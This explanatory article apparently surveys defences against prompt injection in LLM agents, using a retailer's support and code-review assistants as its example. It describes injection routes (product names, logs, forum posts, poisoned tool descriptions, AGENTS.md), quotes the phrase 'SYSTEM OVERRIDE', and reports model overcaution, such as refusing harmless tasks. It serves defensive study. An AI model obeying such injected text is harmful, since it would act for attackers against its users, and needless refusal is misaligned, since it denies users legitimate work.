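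A judge doesn't need training on injections, so it might depend less on the form of the text. Liu's two judges were fairly consistent on the agent benchmarks. At a 1% false positive rate, the Qwen judge caught 57.4% of injections on AgentDojo and 54.3% on τ-bench, and a judge based on Llama 3.1 8B caught 55.3% and 78.3%. Llama 3.1's training data ends six months before AgentDojo's release, so it can't have memorised the benchmark. But on BIPIA, the Qwen judge caught only 14.9% of injections and the Llama judge 8.3%.

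Part of the problem may be the wording of Liu's prompt, which asked about actions or tasks that the user hadn't requested. That wording fits poorly with an injection that only changes the style of an answer. Liu tried only one prompt, but when Fomin tried four with a Llama judge, detection of indirect injections varied from 11% to 93%. The prompt that reached 93% also flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails.

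Larger and newer models face the same trade-off. *SkillHarm* (2026) studies attacks through skills, which are packages of instructions and files that an agent loads. It tested two current models by having them decide whether to block each of an agent's steps. In two sets of attacks, GPT-5.6 Terra missed 4% and 12% of the successful attacks but blocked 42% and 40% of the runs without a successful attack. Claude Sonnet 5 missed more of the successful attacks (36% and 44%) but blocked fewer of the other runs (26% and 14%). Some of those blocks may have been justified, because the other runs may include attacks that the agent resisted.

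Giving a small classifier the user's request can make it less accurate. When Liu included the request in Sheltron's input, detection at a 1% false positive rate on AgentDojo fell from 20.1% to 9.0%, and false alarms on τ-bench rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so its developers may never have trained it on that kind of input.

### Commercial detectors

Liu's test has three main limits. Its tools are simulated, and real web pages and API replies are messier. Its attacks are fixed texts from public benchmarks, but attackers who adapt to a detector lower its detection rate. Mozilla.ai's *Azure Prompt Shields* page gives the same warning about hosted products. Liu also tested no commercial services, which many companies would buy.

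*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested some of these detectors in April on cloud logs and similar records, which companies increasingly give to debugging agents. An attacker can put text in a log by triggering an error message that repeats it. In one example, the message cites a made-up company procedure and recommends a command that would give an account more permissions. Six of the 32 attacks were in the output of CI/CD jobs.

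Microsoft's Prompt Shields and ProtectAI's open detector each caught one attack, and Google's Model Armor caught none. The attack Prompt Shields caught contained the words "SYSTEM OVERRIDE". According to Shah, the detectors caught the same attacks when the log formatting was removed, which supports the critics' argument about form. But Shah gives no counts for that comparison and wrote all the attacks by hand. The sample is also so small that Model Armor's true detection rate on such attacks could be as high as about 11%.

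Shah lists Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails as not inspecting tool results, but LiteLLM's documentation describes an integration that sends those results to Bedrock. Coverage may depend on how the application connects to the service.

Other laboratory results look much better. In August 2026, SecureIQLab published a test of twelve cloud firewalls for web applications. Nine scored 100% on prompt injection, and the lowest score was 35%. These firewalls inspect traffic to and from a website, so the attacks may have been mostly direct, and a perfect score wouldn't show that a product can find an injection in an order record. F5 had the same laboratory test its AI Guardrails product and reports that it blocked 98.36% of 19,679 attacks. Those attacks cover ten categories, including toxic output, and the block rate doesn't measure how many harmless texts the product stops.

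A test plan that SecureIQLab announced in March may provide a broader comparison. *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026) describes separate tests of input, output and retrieval screening. Eight of the plan's 32 scenarios check for false alarms, including false alarms on harmless text that quotes an attack.

Existing detectors handle that kind of text poorly. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) ran LLM Guard, an open-source screening toolkit, on a set in which some harmless prompts contained attack-like language. At a 1% false positive rate it caught no injections, and at 5% it caught 0.3% of them. Unit 42, the research group of security company Palo Alto Networks, compared the built-in protections of several cloud platforms and found that they often flagged harmless requests for code review. A detector that suits the retailer's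 customer chats could therefore hold up many legitimate changes if the retailer also put it in front of its AI reviewer.

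## Which point should catch an attack, and how much screening should carry

A detector that suits customers' messages may fail on order records, so the retailer needs to know which texts pass each screening point before deciding where to rely on a detector. The table covers four attacks: a hostile message from a customer, a poisoned tool description from the parcel company's server, an instruction in a stored forum post, and an AGENTS.md file in a stranger's pull request. "Text and source" means that a detector at that point receives the injection and some record of who wrote it, and "text only" means that it receives the injection without that record.

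| Screening point | Customer's message | Tool description | Forum post | AGENTS.md |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM gateway | Text and source | Text only | Text only | Text only, if the reviewer's calls go through the gateway |
| Tool descriptions, on connection | Nothing | Text and source | Nothing | Nothing |
| Tool results, in the host | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Documents, at ingestion | Nothing | Nothing | Text and source | Nothing |
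| Chunks, at retrieval | Nothing | Nothing | Text, and the source if the pipeline saved it | Nothing |
| Changed files, in CI/CD | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Text and source |

Only the gateway can receive all four, but the customer's message is the only one whose source it can reliably identify, and it can't do that if the application pastes forum posts into the same message. Tool descriptions have their own list in the request, but the host has already merged the tools from every server into that list.

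The row for tool results is empty because none of these attacks arrives in one. The outside seller's product name does arrive in a tool result, and a detector in the host would receive it with the name of the tool that returned it. The forum post would also appear in that row if the retailer offered document search as a tool.

### The earliest point that can enforce a check

*MCP-DPT*, a taxonomy from April 2026, assigns a primary defence and a later, secondary one to each of 49 attacks on MCP systems. It places the primary defence at the first point where somebody has both the information to recognise the attack and the authority to stop it.

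The paper illustrates this with a rug pull, in which a tool turns malicious after it is approved. A registry or an approving user can judge only how the tool appears, so it will pass their check. The host that runs the tool is the first place where anyone can observe the change.

*MCP-DPT* divides responsibility among six layers: the model's provider, the host, the client software, the server, the network connection and the registries that distribute servers. It makes the model's provider primarily responsible for prompt injection in general, and the registries for tool poisoning. The retailer runs neither the model nor the registries, so the earliest points where it can catch an attack are the ones marked "text and source" in the table above.

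The paper also compares 13 defence tools with the 49 attacks. It counts an attack as covered if a defence's design could reasonably detect, block or constrain it, so the results don't measure how often the defences succeed. Eleven of the 13 defences cover tool poisoning and eight cover prompt injection. Ten cover none of the four attacks on the network connection, and none covers more than 38% of the attacks assigned to the host. *MCP-DPT* concludes that developers tend to put defences where tools are easiest to inspect, and that often nobody at that point has enough authority to stop an attack.

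The percentages are rough because two of the paper's tables contradict each other. One lists ToolHive, a program for managing MCP servers, as covering all six registry attacks, and the other lists it as covering none. The gap at the host still matters to the retailer because the host turns the model's reply into a refund.

### Testing the rule against a single late check

Advocates of the gateway prefer one late check that covers every application. For the customer's hostile message, the rule would also put the primary check at the gateway, because that is the earliest point all the retailer's applications share. For the other three attacks, it would put the primary check elsewhere and keep the gateway as the secondary one.

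The condition about authority supports screening at the gateway, though. The retailer's security team may control the gateway but not the code of every host. If a development team never sets up a scan of tool descriptions, the gateway may be the first point where the company can enforce anything.

An attack can also take effect before a late check runs. A gateway that screens requests before forwarding them can still stop AGENTS.md from reaching the model, but it can't stop a malicious `.mcp.json` file, which can start a program on the runner without any call to the model.

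Using both an early and a late detector helps only if they miss different injections. If each catches 60% and their misses are independent, together they catch 84% (1 − 0.4²). When both are the same model reading the same text, the second adds almost nothing. Different detectors also raise different false alarms, so the combined false-positive rate goes up.

The early points have an advantage here because they allow checks that don't depend on wording. The retailer can compare hashes of tool descriptions and hold every AGENTS.md file that an outsider submits. With a detector at the gateway as well, a cleverly worded injection would have to get past two different kinds of check.

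### Limiting what the agent can do

No arrangement of detectors will catch every injection. Suppose the retailer's detectors catch 80% of injections and a dishonest seller tries ten different product names. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The model may ignore an injection that gets through, but the retailer can't count on that. The rival view is therefore to assume that an attacker will sometimes control the model, and to limit what the agent can read, send and change.

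David C bases this argument on the "confused deputy", a privileged program that a less privileged user tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". Designers should therefore ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and restrict those tools with ordinary code.

At the retailer, the refund tool could pay only the card used for the order, only once, and never more than the price. The order tool could return only the logged-in customer's orders, and the assistant could send messages only to her. The worst action an injected product name could then cause is one undeserved refund, however well the seller worded it, and a detector can't guarantee that limit. In GitInject, running the agent only for trusted authors also stopped all nine attacks without recognising any of them.

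David C also cites a stricter rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under that rule, when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The support assistant would then lose the refund tool as soon as it read the seller's product name, so it couldn't complete the return. To comply, the retailer would have to separate the part of the system that reads outside text from the part that issues refunds.

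Limits on tools don't prevent false answers. If a forum post leads the assistant to promise a 90-day return period, the assistant makes no tool call that a limit could block.

### How CaMeL separates planning from data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, makes this separation by using two models. A planner decides which tools to call, and a quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026).

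1. The planner receives the customer's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short Python program that looks up the order, gets the purchase date and issues a refund if the date is recent enough.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the order record in a variable. The planner never receives the record.
3. The quarantined model reads the record and returns the date.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks where the values in the call came from and applies the retailer's security policies. A policy might forbid refunds to an account number that came from a seller's text.

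The seller's product name can't add a step, because the planner wrote the program before any model read the name. The name could still cause the quarantined model to return a false date, and the program would then issue a refund it shouldn't. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and it only lets an attacker choose among steps the planner already allowed.

CaMeL doesn't cover all four attacks in the table. It trusts the customer's message, since that is the request it has to carry out. It also trusts tool descriptions, so the parcel company's poisoned description would reach the planner. *SPA* (2026) describes another design, ACE, which defines the tools it needs from the user's request alone, then looks for installed tools that match. This keeps malicious descriptions out of the planning, but the task fails if no installed tool matches.

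Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap in systems where agents give each other tasks. In their demonstration, a user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, but the applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent included both the summary and the injection in its request to a notification agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted and added the email. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes data like this summary through a separate channel that the next planner can't read.

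### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested both versions on five models, without security policies. On MultiAgentDojo, which divides AgentDojo's tools among several agents, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL. The rate fell to 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL and to zero with multi-CaMeL.

They measured the loss in performance on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were smaller, at 13.4 and 0.85 points. The researchers also had to add the format of every tool's output to the tool descriptions, because the planner writes code for data it won't read.

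The strongest models also had the least to gain from CaMeL. Without it, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks on MultiAgentDojo, and Fable 5 resisted 98.5%, though Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. But these were fixed attacks from a public benchmark, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that attackers who adapted to their target have had some success against every frontier model in large-scale tests. The case for CaMeL is that its limits on the planner don't depend on how persuasive the injection is.

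Designs with fixed plans complete far fewer tasks when the planner can't foresee the steps. According to Li and colleagues, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way, so AgentDojo makes these designs look better than they would on open-ended work. All the tasks in their own benchmark, AgentDyn, require such changes, and *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) notes that CaMeL completed none of them. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026), a position paper, argues that agents must be able to revise their plans and security policies during a task, since even a harmless error such as a missing software component can break a fixed plan. But if an agent revises its plan after reading outside text, that text may influence the new plan.

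Results also depend on how a developer implements the design. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style control and Progent, which restricts tool calls by policy, on five models, using 200 combinations of attack and task per model. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks, and Progent cut completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with task-completion data. These were *INFUSE*'s own adaptations for agents that use a command shell, so the results don't count against the original designs, but they do suggest that a company building its own version should test whether it works.

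Sequeira and colleagues' Agent-Sentry limits an agent without a fixed plan. It learns from earlier successful runs which tool calls are normal and where their values usually come from. It blocks calls that don't fit and sends doubtful ones for further checks, ending with an LLM judge. On AgentDojo and AgentDyn together, it blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed about 95% of harmless runs. The support assistant handles similar requests every day, so Agent-Sentry would soon have enough history to learn from. But if it stopped 5% of legitimate returns, many customers would need an employee's help.

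### Training the model to resist

Another approach is to train the model to ignore injections. Shaikh and Montaruli found that models already differ greatly in how well they resist them, with attacks succeeding on 0.4% of runs with one model and 49.7% with another.

Such training can make a model too wary. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to change a password without further help, but stopped to ask the user for a verification code that its tools could provide. Earlier training methods had taught it to resist instructions in tool results, but had given it much less practice in following legitimate ones.

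RAISED tries to avoid this by having the model learn from its own behaviour.

1. A frozen copy of the model invents small tasks with working tools and solves them. Many of these tasks require it to follow legitimate guidance in a tool result. An automatic check discards the failures.
2. The same copy writes injections and chooses where to put them in the tool results.
3. A second copy trains on the solved tasks, half of them with injections added. At each token, it learns to predict what the frozen copy predicted without the injection.

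Training minimises the sum of D_KL(*q*ᵢ ‖ *p*(· | *h*′ᵢ)) over all tokens *i* that the model wrote. *q*ᵢ is the frozen copy's probability distribution for the next token after clean text, *p* is the trained copy's distribution, and *h*′ᵢ is the preceding text with or without the injection. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions match.

Dhouib and colleagues compared RAISED with Meta's Prompt Guard 2, used to filter tool results, and with SecAlign++, an earlier training method. The table shows their results for Gemma 4 12B, an open Google model.

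| Benchmark | Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% |
| AgentDojo | Prompt Guard 2 | 84.5% | 42.9% | 16.1% |
| AgentDojo | SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% |
| AgentDojo | RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% |
| AgentDyn | None | 61.7% | 55.5% | 53.4% |
| AgentDyn | Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 34.1% | 37.9% |
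| AgentDyn | SecAlign++ | 45.6% | 46.2% | 1.0% |
| AgentDyn | RAISED | 60.0% | 55.5% | 1.6% |

Prompt Guard 2 barely affected harmless tasks, but under attack the agent completed about 21 percentage points fewer tasks on both benchmarks than it did with no defence. RAISED stopped far more attacks, and on AgentDojo it let the agent complete more tasks under attack than it did with no defence. These results are strong evidence against relying on Prompt Guard 2 alone, but weaker evidence against screening in general, because other detectors and gentler responses to an alarm might do better.

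The advantage was smaller on Qwen3.8-27B, which already resisted most attacks. RAISED reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 5.8% to 0.9%. Spotlighting, which only marks outside text as untrusted and needs no training, also reached 0.9%. On Gemma, however, spotlighting slightly increased attack success, to 43.9%.

Dhouib and colleagues claim robustness only against fixed attacks. They tried a program that adapts its injections to the target model, but in most configurations it got no signal it could learn from, and they don't count its failure as evidence of resistance. They tested no model larger than 30 billion parameters. A company can use RAISED only if it has the model's weights, so a company that uses a closed model depends on its provider's training.

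### The reply from the defenders of screening

The retailer can add a detector without rebuilding its assistant or training a model, which matters most for applications already in use. Newer filters are also designed to interfere less. *CausalArmor* (2026) describes a filter that cleans outside text only when that text appears to be the dominant cause of the agent's next action, and claims that it matches the security of strict system-level defences while keeping the speed and usefulness of an undefended agent.

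Screening also produces records. Zhang and colleagues argue that companies should treat attacks on these applications as a normal part of operations and prepare to investigate them. They recommend logging which documents the search returned, who wrote them and a hash of each passage. They would also flag unexpected fields and overlong text in tool results, such as a sentence in a field that should contain only "true" or "false". If a refund limit blocks a suspicious payment, the retailer learns that something went wrong. With these logs, it could also find the forum post responsible and the other customers whose questions retrieved it.

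The retailer could keep such logs without letting the detector block anything, so this is an argument for monitoring more than for filtering.

The hardest agents to protect are those that would be useless with fewer permissions. An email assistant has to read strangers' messages and send replies, and a programming agent has to run commands. Screening may be one of the few defences left for these agents, but they are also where a missed injection can do the most damage. A detector that misses one attack in five may be acceptable for an assistant whose worst action is a single refund, but not as the main protection for an agent that holds the keys for publishing software. An agent with those keys needs a person to approve its most consequential actions.

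### What official guidance recommends

David C's December 2025 advice for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre follows TS 104 223, the European standards body ETSI's baseline security requirements for AI systems. He wants developers and the people responsible for the risk of prompt injection to understand that no product can remove it completely. In the design, he puts more weight on code that constrains the system's actions than on keeping malicious text away from the model.

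Measures that make an attack harder, such as marking outside text as data, come next, followed by monitoring. Attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works, so failed tool calls can reveal them early. David C tells buyers of detectors to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer vendors who understand how their product reduces the risk.

Other developers of defences recommend a similar combination. Dhouib and colleagues, one of whom works at Google DeepMind, describe RAISED as an addition to access control, sandboxing and minimal permissions, not a replacement for them. GitHub gives the agents in its workflows read-only permissions and then runs a detector on their output. David C advises that if a system can't tolerate the risk that remains after such measures, it may not be a good use for a language model.
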